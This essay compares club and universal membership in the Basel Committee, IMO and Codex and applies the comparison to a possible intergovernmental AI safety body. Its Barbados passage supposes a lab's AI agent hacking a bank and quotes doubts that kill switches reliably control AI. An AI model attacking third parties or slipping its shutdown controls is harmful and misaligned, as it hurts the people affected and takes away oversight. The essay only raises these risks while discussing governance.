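# Club or universal membership for technical standard-setters: the Basel Committee, IMO, Codex and a possible AI safety body

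## What a membership rule decides, and how the three bodies differ

A technical standard-setter is an international body that writes detailed rules or benchmarks for an industry, which states then apply. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes them for banks, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for ships and the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food. Delegates agree on the text, but none of the three bodies has its own inspectors, so national supervisors, port officials and food laboratories check compliance.

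A Basel standard sets the minimum amount of shareholders' money a bank must have behind a home loan, so that losses fall on the bank's owners before its depositors. The 1972 collision regulations, one of the treaties that IMO looks after, require two motor ships meeting head-on to both turn to starboard. When a country imports apples, its laboratories may compare the pesticide on them with a Codex limit. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) includes the principles a specialised committee uses to assess such residues.

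The Basel Committee is a club, a body that admits only states or authorities its existing members select. IMO and Codex have universal membership, meaning that any state, or any member of the UN family of organisations, may join. Governments would face the same choice if they created an AI safety body, an intergovernmental organisation that sets safety standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Companies in a few countries build those models, but a bad standard would affect people in every country. Governments could admit only the countries that matter most to the technology, admit every country, or find some way to do both.

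### Five questions inside one

"Membership" is often used to cover several separate questions: who may join, who sits on the inner organ (a smaller council or committee inside the larger body, with its own rule for selecting members), how members take decisions, when a rule takes effect, and who follows it in practice. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, treats membership and control separately. Every UN member has an equal vote in the General Assembly, for example, but only the permanent members of the Security Council can veto Council resolutions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, divides control into the number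 of votes each member has, the majority needed for a decision, and the seats on smaller organs. According to the note, states join more readily when they can block decisions, but bodies that let them do so decide slowly; majority voting is quicker but may put off states that expect to lose.

A membership rule can also affect when a body starts work, which is easier to overlook. Many treaties have an entry-into-force threshold, which is the number of states, or share of an industry, that must accept the treaty before it binds those that accepted it. The convention that created the IMO needed 21 states, seven of them with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. The organisation was to be open to all states, but it did not exist until the convention took effect in March 1958, ten years after delegates finished the text.

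Tarsia, an invented country, grows mangoes and belongs to Codex, where it has one vote. A Codex committee takes up the residue limit for a fungicide that Tarsian growers depend on. Tarsia sends no one, because the committee meets abroad and the food ministry has no travel budget. It has no data to submit either, because nobody has measured residues on Tarsian mangoes. The delegations that attend settle on a limit using data from cooler countries with less fungus, and Tarsia has no influence on the result despite being a member.

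Tarsia has no seat on the Basel Committee. But a foreign group owns its largest bank, and the group's home supervisor, a Basel member, applies Basel standards to the whole group. Foreign lenders ask Tarsia's other banks for their Basel ratios before lending to them. After a few years the Tarsian supervisor writes the ratios into its own rulebook, although no treaty requires it to and it had no part in choosing the numbers.

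Members of a standard-setting body cannot always attend its meetings. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules of procedure, the budget pays travel costs for Executive Committee members from developing countries, but not for ordinary delegations. Donors have tried to fill this gap through the Codex Trust Fund, whose second phase supported 43 projects in 62 countries. Members of a club can be shut out too. Russia's central bank is still on the Basel Committee's list of members, although it has lost access to the meetings and services of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee.

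In shipping, the law itself puts pressure on outsiders. A slide presentation, IMO's *The international regulatory framework for preventing pollution from ships* (2025), quotes a clause in MARPOL, the main pollution treaty, that requires parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment". A shipowner whose government never accepted MARPOL therefore faces its requirements when entering a party's port. IMO's *Port State Control* page describes port inspections as a second line of defence behind the flag State, the country where a ship is registered and whose law governs it.

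### The three bodies side by side

Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the members are central banks and bank supervisors, not states. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 of them from 28 jurisdictions, including four from the United States. Admission depends on how much a country's banking sector matters to international financial stability. The Committee recommends new members to an oversight group, which also endorses its major decisions. That group consists of the heads of the same institutions, so there is effectively no smaller inner body. The Committee decides by consensus, adopting a text without a vote when no member sustains a formal objection. Its decisions have no legal force, but members promise to put the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date. Outsiders can comment on drafts, normally for 90 days, and some sit in a consultative group that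 lets them give their views early in the process, but they take no part in the decision.

IMO admits any UN member that accepts its convention; most other states need the approval of two thirds of existing members. Its Assembly elects a Council of 40. Ten seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, ten to those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and twenty to states with special maritime interests, taking geography into account. The shipping-services group in IMO's *Council Members* list for 2026–27 includes Liberia and Panama alongside China and the United States, so the group is not a ranking of general economic power. The Council handles the budget and work programme and performs the Assembly's functions between sessions, except for recommending safety and pollution rules to governments. The committees that develop those rules include every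 member. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority decides unless the convention or a particular treaty provides otherwise.

Joining IMO does not by itself bind a state to IMO's treaties, which it accepts one at a time. Early treaties usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment. IMO explains that this often meant an amendment needed more acceptances than the treaty itself had needed to enter into force, which led to long delays. Later treaties use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object beforehand. This is efficient, but a government with nobody reading the drafts can take on a new obligation without noticing.

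A member of the UN's food or health agency (FAO or WHO) joins the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) by sending a notification. A regional bloc that belongs to either agency may also join, and on matters within its powers it can vote in place of its member states, with one vote for each that is present. The Executive Committee, made up of a chair, three vice-chairs, regional coordinators and one further member from each of seven regions, screens proposals for new work and monitors their progress. The full Commission adopts the standards. It must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only when that fails, by a majority of votes cast. The quorum for this can be as small as a fifth of the membership, but no fewer than 25 members. An adopted standard is a recommendation that acquires legal force when a government writes it into national law, though the World Trade Organization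 (WTO) uses Codex standards as a benchmark in food disputes, which gives exporters a reason to care about the standards.

| | Basel Committee | IMO | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Authorities that existing members select | Any state | Any member of FAO or WHO |
| Who sits on the inner organ | No smaller organ | 40 elected states, half for their stake in shipping or trade | Officers, coordinators and seven regional members |
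| How members decide | Consensus | One vote each, normally by majority | Consensus first, then majority vote |
| When a rule takes effect | When members put it into domestic rules | Treaties at a threshold; many amendments by tacit acceptance | As advice on adoption; as law when a state enacts it |
| Who follows it in practice | Members, and outsiders that copy it | Treaty parties, and foreign ships in their ports | States that enact it, and exporters to them |

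The split between club and universal membership does not neatly match the other differences among the three bodies. Codex admits almost any country but, like the Basel Committee, seeks consensus. The Basel Committee, a closed body, issues standards without legal force, while IMO, which is open to all countries, produces binding treaties. So if Basel standards turn out to be stricter than IMO's, slower to produce, or more widely copied, the admission rule is only one possible cause.

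### When should states restrict membership?

Koremenos and colleagues presume that states design institutions to serve their own goals, and they offer three conjectures about membership, each of which assumes other things are equal. They use the word "conjectures" because they explain their reasoning but don't derive the claims formally.

Koremenos and colleagues propose that membership becomes more restrictive as the enforcement problem becomes more severe, meaning that participants have a stronger incentive to cheat on an agreement. For example, a government that quietly lets its banks hold less capital allows them to lend more cheaply than their rivals, at least until something goes wrong. Koremenos and colleagues measure the problem by how much weight a state must place on the future for cooperation to be worthwhile. Take a hypothetical agreement that is worth 3 a year to a country while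 everybody keeps it. Cheating brings 5 this year and then 1 every year after, because the others stop complying. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if the country values each year's benefits at least half as much as the previous year's. If cheating brings 9 in the first year, the required weight rises to three quarters.

A smaller membership can help because states are more tempted to leave the work to others as a group grows. If members can keep the benefits to themselves, states also have a reason to accept the obligations of membership. Punishment is harder to target in a group, since when one of three parties cheats, the other two may have to suspend cooperation with each other to punish it. But exclusion works only where members can withhold the benefit, which is possible with an alliance's defense but not with the protection of the ozone layer.

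Membership should also be more restrictive when governments are uncertain about each other's preferences. A letter asking to join reveals little about a state's intentions. A demanding entry test helps to sort applicants, because a state that intends to break the rules will find it too burdensome. The WTO, for example, makes applicants bring key domestic rules into line with its own.

Under the remaining conjecture, by contrast, membership becomes more inclusive as the distribution problem becomes more severe. This problem arises when several agreements would each leave everyone better off than no agreement, but the participants disagree about which to choose. A low residue limit suits countries whose farmers do not need the pesticide, while a higher one suits Tarsia. More members allow more trades, so a state that does badly against one partner can do well against another. States also worry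 somewhat less about a single rival's gain when there are many members.

When an issue has both a serious enforcement problem and a serious distribution problem, the two therefore favour opposite membership rules. Koremenos and colleagues see no way to resolve this conflict through membership alone. They suggest restricting entry to help enforcement and bringing more issues into the bargain to ease the dispute over distribution.

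They also remark that agreements on technical standards often pose no enforcement problem, since everyone gains from wider participation and nobody gains by defecting. If this were true of all technical standards, it would settle the case for universal membership. It is true of the rule for ships meeting head-on, since no captain profits from turning the wrong way, but much less true of a rule against dumping oily waste, which costs money to obey, or of a capital requirement. Calling a rule "technical" reveals little about the temptation to break it, so the relevant question for an AI standard is what a developer or its government would save by ignoring it.

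*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reports on eight case studies that accompanied the theory. The conjectures about uncertainty and distribution each found clear support in two cases. The enforcement conjecture failed in all three cases that addressed it, though in two of them with qualifications. States rarely expel one another from international arrangements, so exclusion is a weak threat. Sometimes exclusion also can't solve the problem. If German factories dump chemicals into a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement without Germany won't stop the pollution.

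That result weakens the simplest argument for a club, that exclusion can punish cheats, but not the argument that a demanding entry test shows who means to cooperate. The evidence is thin, though. Koremenos and colleagues drew on eight studies of subjects such as NATO enlargement, prisoners of war and aviation, and none examined bank supervision, ship safety or food standards.

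## The case for a club

Supporters of clubs argue that a small group can get a good rule written and kept where a large one can't. They don't usually deny that outsiders have a stake in the rules. In their view, a few states carry on the dangerous activity, so those states can deal with most of the danger between them. A few governments can also reach agreement sooner than 190. If they want similar things, they will accept a stricter rule than a mixed group would, and if they trust each other, they can share information that none of them would share with the whole world. Once membership is worth having, other states will raise their own standards to get in.

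Political scientists call this approach minilateralism, and much of their research on it concerns climate policy. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, concluded that small groups could help in limited ways but would probably not persuade an unwilling major emitter to act. A government could accept one step of the argument for a club and reject the next.

### A few states carry on the activity

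Moisés Naím, one of the writers Falkner discusses, looks for a "magic number": the fewest countries that can have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change, Naím puts it at about 20 countries, which produce 75 to 80% of global emissions. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues note in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that a small number of countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain behind it.

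Choosing a club's members is difficult because different measures give different countries a plausible claim to join. The climate clubs in Falkner's survey range from two members, the United States and China, to 20. Falkner compares countries by their share of emissions, economic output and population. China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India rank in the top ten on all three measures, but Japan, Canada and Brazil do so on only two, and nine more countries on only one. Governments founding an AI club could disagree in the same way about whether to count chip factories, data centres or leading developers.

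The list can also go out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more countries could afford it. Supporters of a club can reply that the frontier moves too, so only a few can afford the most capable systems. That is a good answer if only frontier systems are dangerous, but if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, more and more states will be able to build them and the club will have to keep growing.

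### Fewer parties agree sooner

Negotiation is easier in a small group partly because fewer pairs of governments might want a side deal. Twenty governments make 190 pairs, while 190 make 17,955. Negotiators also have fewer national circumstances to allow for, and Falkner adds that they have less reason to posture when they meet behind closed doors.

Advocates of negotiating in small groups often cite the 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen. Delegates negotiated for two weeks without producing the treaty they had come for. At the end, the leaders of a few large emitters, including the United States, China and India, met informally and agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, a short political statement that UN negotiators later built into their own agreements.

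Falkner cautions that the leaders in the same episode succeeded because they left out the hardest question, how to divide the cost of cutting emissions. The early rounds of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also went well with a small group, but there each government stood to gain within a few years. So a small group seems to speed up talks between governments that already have a bargain within reach, but it doesn't make any government willing to pay.

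Defenders of clubs can reasonably argue that a short text signed by the states that matter is worth more than a long one nobody signs. For AI, Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of frontier states, or of aligned states with the right expertise, might have to deal with pressing risks first, and that broad membership matters more where governments need a lasting consensus. None of this evidence comes from a body that writes detailed technical rules, so the Basel Committee's record matters more than Copenhagen's.

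### Like-minded states accept stricter rules

Five hypothetical states are negotiating a safety standard on a scale from 0 to 10. Each will accept any level up to its own ceiling, and the ceilings are 9, 8, 7, 3 and 1. In this example, the negotiators always settle on the strictest level their decision rule allows.

If the first three states form a club and decide by consensus, they settle on 7, because the third state blocks anything higher. If all five decide by consensus, they settle on 1, which is much worse. A majority vote among all five also yields 7, since three of them will vote for it, and it leaves no state out. But the states with ceilings of 3 and 1 may not comply with a standard they opposed.

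| Who belongs | How they decide | Resulting level | States that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three strictest | Consensus | 7 | 3 of 3 |
| All five | Consensus | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| All five | Majority vote | 7 | 3 of 5 |
| All five | Each sets its own level | 9, 8, 7, 3 and 1 | 5 of 5 |

The club's advantage therefore depends on the decision rule, compliance and size. If the outvoted states comply, five states follow a standard of 7 under the open body, compared with three under the club. If they ignore the result, the two bodies achieve much the same in practice. The club clearly produces a stricter standard only where the alternative is consensus among all states.

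The last row of the table comes from a more basic objection. Many scholars assume a trade-off between how many members an agreement has and how strict it is. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a bargaining model to show that this trade-off depends on requiring all members to set their policies at the same level. If they can choose different levels, it disappears for a broad class of problems. In the example, five states that each go up to their own ceiling supply 28 units of strictness in total, compared with 21 from the club and 5 from universal consensus.

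Whether governments can use that option depends on the subject. Countries can cut emissions by different amounts, and every cut helps, but two ships meeting head-on need to follow the same rule. With AI, a dangerous model might come from whichever country requires the least of its developers. In that case, everyone's risk depends on the state at 1 rather than on the total of 28. A club of three doesn't solve that problem either, because it leaves the same state outside.

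*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) also calls the supposed trade-off too simple and probably misleading. It argues that depth has several dimensions. A government deciding whether to join may react to one feature of an agreement and care little about another.

A cruder problem with the premise is that states can be like-minded in wanting very little. The Bush administration set up the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol. Its leading members included the United States, Australia and Canada, whose governments at the time doubted the need for urgent action. According to Falkner, the members disbanded it after five years, with little visible effect on emissions. In the example, the states with ceilings of 3 and 1 could also form a harmonious club,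 but its standard would be 1.

### Members can share secrets

A standard for frontier AI may have to specify which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. The people writing it might need to know how a model helped a tester attack a power grid, and governments are unlikely to share that with 190 delegations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers how governments might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its list of founders starts with the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information.

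However, trust among a club's members does not show them what rivals outside it are doing. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, not only the places where governments already trust each other. Ryan concedes that wide groups of states have also found it hard to agree on inspection. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that had taken a decade of work.

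Ho and colleagues see some hope that AI training can be monitored. Large training runs need so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect them, and automated monitoring might let inspectors examine a run more closely without learning a state's secrets.

Taken by itself, the argument from secrecy also favours one country acting alone over a club. Forethought lists weaker information security as a possible disadvantage of an international project compared with one run by the United States alone, because more parties are involved. Secrecy matters less for a standard-setter than for a body that inspects laboratories or builds models, since a standard-setter can publish the required level of safety and keep only the sensitive test material confidential.

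### Admission as a reward

GATT began with 23 countries in the 1940s, and by April 2015 its successor, the WTO, had 161 members. Members got lower tariffs, access to each other's markets and a procedure for settling disputes. They could deny these benefits to outsiders, so outsiders had a reason to join and accept the rules.

Countries outside a climate agreement still benefit from a stable climate. The economist William Nordhaus therefore proposed a climate club with a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. Members would put a tariff on imports from all other countries, and Falkner reports that a uniform rate of 2% would be enough. In the five-state example, the state with a ceiling of 3 might accept 7, without changing its view of the rule, if staying out would hurt it more than the stricter rule would.

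States have more to withhold from non-members in AI than in climate policy. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could make access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on participation. They could also refuse AI products from countries that an international body hasn't certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

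Falkner doubts that large countries outside a club would give in to its penalties. When the European Union announced that it would bring international airlines into its carbon market, the United States, China and India challenged the plan. But no government ever challenged the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, under GATT or WTO rules, partly because all the major economies had agreed to be bound by the treaty. This suggests that penalties work on small hold-outs once the big states have joined, but are much less effective at getting the big states to join.

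Koremenos and colleagues also found little sign that states use exclusion to enforce agreements. Ho and colleagues add that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later because it made its decisions without them. Some clubs admit members in stages to ease this problem.

### Agreement among the great powers

*The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, Drezner's essay summarising the book *All Politics Is Global* (2007), gives a different account of why clubs succeed. Drezner argues that governments that regulate large markets, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union, write the rules and others follow. On this account, agreement among such governments is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules on any cross-border issue.

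Whether countries agree on a standard depends on how hard it would be for each to change its existing rules. Change is hardest in industries, such as farming, that can't easily move or switch to something else, because people who can't leave a business put their effort into politics instead.

The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007) describes the four outcomes that follow. When the United States and the European Union agree and other countries don't strongly object, the result is harmonised standards that work. If other countries do resist, the two avoid universal bodies and issue club standards. When the two disagree and each has a group of allies, rival standards emerge. When they disagree and other countries are also divided, governments adopt sham standards, principles that mean little and that nobody can enforce.

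Finance is Drezner's example of club standards. After the crises of the 1990s, the United States and Europe both wanted tighter financial regulation, but it imposed high costs on banks in developing countries. The two powers therefore worked through small bodies such as the Financial Stability Forum. On genetically modified food, by contrast, American and European regulators wrote different rules, neither side could get the other to change, and the rest of the world split between them.

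Drezner's account supports only some clubs, though it is often taken as support for clubs in general. In his account, great powers use a club when they already agree and a universal body is in their way. They can switch forums easily, so the admission rule itself explains rather little. A club that includes every great power should do well if they agree, but one that leaves a great power out is likely to face a rival. Drezner later accepted in Cato Unbound (2007) that cooperation among like-minded states isn't enough for some problems, and gave global warming and pandemic prevention as problems on which the great powers had reached no agreement.

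"Necessary and sufficient" is a strong claim to rest on four case studies, one of which Drezner calls a possible exception. In that case, campaigners for access to AIDS medicines won a public-health exemption from patent rules in 2001, although Drezner thinks the great powers later narrowed it. Ann Florini, replying to the essay, objected that the campaign had lasting effects on drug companies' behavior, and that a few American corporations had originally put patents on the trade agenda. Florini also expected China and India to become makers of global rules, and anyone applying the theory to AI today would have to count more powers than the United States and the European Union.

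### Who wants a club for AI

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies", which the essay does not name, and then welcome other countries prepared to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their rules on the biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks of AI. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

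The coalition would do much more than set standards. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, so the coalition would organise mutual defence, and its members would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. A country could therefore be refused membership because of its politics even if its developers passed every safety test.

Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* had earlier attacked the strategy, which Amodei called "entente", as flawed and contrary to United States security interests. Ryan objects that the risks Amodei describes extend beyond the coalition's borders, and that governments designed the nuclear inspection system for rivals as well as friends.

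Under Drezner's typology, if China stayed outside the coalition and could still build frontier models, the likely result would be rival standards. Amodei in effect answers that the coalition would control the chips and be in the strongest position to contain and outcompete any regime that stayed out. That might work, but the coalition's safety rules would then reach only as far as its export controls held.

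Forethought is more specific about membership. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a communications satellite network. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus four that the chip supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China would not be a founder because the United States presumably wouldn't accept it, and Taiwan would not be one so that China could join more easily later. Votes would be proportional to shares, and the United States would hold 52% of the shares, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

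Forethought proposes a joint project to develop AGI, so members would pay for training runs, host data centres and agree to stop frontier training elsewhere. A body that only writes safety standards needs no shareholders and has less reason to choose founders for their chip factories. But Forethought's argument for starting small also applies to a standards body. It calls its list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but accepts it because it may be the only feasible way to keep a single country from making every decision. It expects such a project to be more feasible than one led by the UN, but less legitimate and less likely to include China.

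### Friends and experts

The arguments so far assume that a club chooses members who suit its task. In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), the political scientist Christina Davis found that states often choose partners for geopolitical alignment (a shared outlook on international security) instead. Davis examined the entry rules of 322 intergovernmental organisations. Few check applicants against objective performance standards, and most leave the criteria vague and let existing members decide.

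Davis and Tyler Pratt then studied which states joined 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They measured alignment by alliances and by how similarly states voted at the UN, and compared it with trade ties, which should matter more in an economic body. Alignment accounted for nearly half of the membership decisions. Aligned states can also join on easier terms. For example, allies of the United States carried out fewer economic reforms on entering GATT than other applicants did.

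This finding seriously weakens the claim that clubs produce stricter rules. Suppose that in the five-state example the states with ceilings of 9, 7 and 3 are military allies, while the state at 8 is their rival. The allies form a club, decide by consensus and settle on 3. Their shared views on security are a poor guide to how much safety testing each will accept. The finding also weakens the idea that a demanding entry test separates serious applicants from the rest, because members can relax the test to admit a friendly state.

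This weakens the argument about secrets less. Davis points out that a record of security cooperation gives governments some evidence of whether a partner will keep its word, and that allies can trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. A government choosing whom to trust with dangerous test results may be right to prefer an ally to a more competent non-ally.

The study covers formal organisations of states, so it doesn't directly describe the Basel Committee, but it would apply to an intergovernmental AI safety body. If that body's founders wanted to choose members for competence, they would have to write the admission test in advance and be prepared to turn away an ally that failed it.

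## The case for universal membership

The main case for universal membership rests on how far the danger reaches. Supporters hold that people exposed to a risk should have a say in controlling it, and that danger can come from whichever country regulates least. They also expect governments to apply rules more readily if they helped to write them, and they expect excluded states to set up their own bodies. A more modest advantage is that a body open to any state has no admission test for its founders to bend in favour of their friends.

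The moral claim about voice and the practical claim about the least regulated country can each hold without the other. Suppose only three countries could ever build frontier models. There would be no havens for careless developers, but Tarsia, the invented mango exporter, could still complain that three foreign governments were deciding how much danger its people live with. Now suppose a fourth country can also build the models, and its government lets developers work there without safety rules. The other three would want that country to follow the standard even if its own people faced no danger. But if a tariff could make it comply, they wouldn't need to give it a say.

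### A say for those at risk

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said in his opening speech that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Later that month in Shanghai, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Guterres 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*).

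A failure of frontier AI could hurt people in countries that had no part in building it. The argument for universal membership is that people who bear a serious risk that others create should have some say in controlling it. Governments represent their people in international bodies, so the governments of these countries should have seats.

The last step is the easiest to attack, because some governments don't represent their people. Giving each country one vote also means that a person in a country of one million has a thousand times as much weight as a person in a country of one billion. Supporters can answer that nobody else can represent Tarsia's people, and that a club gives them no weight at all.

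A harder objection is that outsiders can have a say without being members, as they already do by commenting on the Basel Committee's drafts. But a committee can read a comment and ignore it, which it can't do with a member's vote.

An affected country may also want something other than membership. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports a conversation with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November. Mottley complained that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. But she also agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She agreed too that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, and she would make this a condition of sale.

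Barbados could try to get both through its own laws and contracts, without sitting on any standards body. But a customer's switch works only on what the customer bought, so it would not stop an agent attacking the bank from a computer abroad. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also doubts that such switches are reliable. *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (Prokerala, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone claiming absolute control of the kill switch, even the AI's creator, "is fooling you". If he is right, Barbados depends heavily on the tests a model passed before release, so it has good reason to want a part in setting them.

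### Danger from the least careful country

The practical argument for universal membership is that countries outside a club can become havens. If one country requires a costly safety test, a developer can move its work to another that doesn't. A government that fears losing the developer may then weaken its own test, and its neighbours may follow. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres warned in September of such a race to the bottom and said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

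Open admission does not by itself eliminate a haven. In the five-state example, if the danger comes from the laxest country, everyone's protection is limited by the state with a ceiling of 1. Universal consensus would leave protection at 1, and that state could ignore a majority vote for 7.

So supporters need to show that membership brings something, such as money and training, that would raise the lowest state. A government with no objection to testing models may accept only a weak standard because it can't afford the tests. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If help raised the state at 1 to 5, everyone's protection would rise to 3, the level of the next weakest state.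 Helping that state too would raise protection further.

The UN has begun to organise help of this kind. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, with 27 centres in five regions, and a global fund that Guterres has proposed. But a club could pay for the same help, so the need to build capacity is a clearer reason for funding than for open membership.

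Critics can also point out that very few countries could be havens today. Guterres himself told the Geneva meeting that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. A country with no large data centres can't host a frontier training run, so a club of the countries that can host one would include every possible haven.

One reply is that more countries will become able to train dangerous models, since training a model to a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Another is that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more countries could host a dangerous model once someone had copied or published it. The strength of the no-havens argument for universal membership therefore depends on what the standard covers. The argument gives little reason to admit 190 states to a body that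 regulates only the training of frontier models, but a much better one if the rules also cover who may run them and with what safeguards.

A government that wants to run a haven might decline to join. In a video message at Bridgetown, French President Emmanuel Macron suggested a remedy, arguing that states should make market access conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty for a climate club. A universal body might find the penalty easier to defend, because any state facing it could have joined on the same terms as everyone else.

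### Helping to write the rules

Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that a durable international approach had to give all states a meaningful stake, including those that lack leading models, great wealth or large arsenals (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

Governments may be more likely to apply a rule they helped negotiate, for two plausible reasons. Their officials know what the rule is for and can defend it at home. They may also have had it changed to suit their own country, which makes it easier to apply.

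Wider participation could also improve the rule itself. According to allAfrica, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in a brief that AI models perform much worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The panel recommends that countries test systems in their own languages. If the people designing a safety test speak only English and Chinese, a model could pass it and still give dangerous instructions in a creole that none of them thought to test. This seems a stronger reason for wide participation than the hope that governments will feel loyal to a text they helped write, because it would hold even if helping to write the text made no difference to compliance.

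Governments do adopt rules they had no part in writing, as Tarsia's bank supervisor did with the Basel ratios, which counts against the premise. Attendance may also not be what causes compliance, since the governments that bother to attend may be the ones that already intend to comply. Supporters can reply that Tarsia copied the ratios because foreign lenders asked for them. A government's own willingness matters more where no lender or customer applies that pressure.

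Using a seat also costs money. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, ask for a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They report that 170 countries attended the Geneva meeting. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries, roughly two thirds, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Governments that new to the subject may need expert staff as much as travel funding.

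### Rival bodies and members who block

Excluded states can set up a competing body, and two sets of rules may be worse than one. Guterres argued in Geneva that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world and "protects no one". A developer facing two safety standards might have to test every model twice, or might choose the one that was easier to meet.

But universal membership doesn't prevent rival bodies. China fully supported the UN's Global Digital Compact, the agreement behind the Geneva meeting, and also backs its own World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Drezner, rival standards appear when great powers with allies disagree about the rules, and admitting them to the same body would not remove the disagreement. The premise is more convincing for states that would accept the club's rule if they could join, because exclusion gives them a reason to look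 elsewhere.

A state that dislikes the whole project may join to block it. Under consensus, one such member is enough, and a larger body is more likely to contain one. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a given draft, the draft would pass about 82% of the time in a body of 20 but only about 15% of the time in a body of 190. Allies tend to object together, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

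Majority voting, which both IMO and Codex allow, stops a single member from blocking a rule. But outvoted members may ignore the rule, or leave and found the kind of rival body that open membership was supposed to prevent.

Supporters can also argue that an obstructive state does damage from outside the body, by sheltering developers who want to avoid the rule. That is true, but a member with a veto can stop every other state from having a standard, which an outsider cannot do. Universal membership is therefore hard to defend for an AI safety body if every member has a veto. It is much easier to defend if a majority can adopt a standard, or if willing members can go ahead without the rest.

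### Safety as a global public good

Some supporters make an economic case, calling AI safety a global public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define such a good as one that a country can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can shut another country out of. A stable climate meets both conditions. Fish in the open ocean fail the first, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network fails the second, because its owners can refuse to connect a customer. Economists call that kind of good a club good.

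Markets tend to supply too little of a public good. A company that makes its model safer pays the whole cost, while the benefit spreads to people who will never be its customers. Governments are also tempted to let others pay. Suppose a method for testing models costs 50 to develop and is worth 1 to each of 100 countries. It is worth 100 to them together, so they ought to develop it. But no country will spend 50 to gain 1, so without an agreement to share the cost, nobody develops it.

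The apparent need for a body with every country in it disappears if a single large country would gain 60 from the method. That country will pay the 50 by itself, and the other 99 will get the method free. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and enough to gain that they will supply the good whatever others do.

A good can benefit everybody without everybody helping to produce it. If the United States and China could make frontier AI safe between them, Tarsia would benefit without taking part. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and the states with the most power over them. If 190 governments are all responsible for AI safety, the few that could change how companies build frontier models may find it easier to avoid blame.

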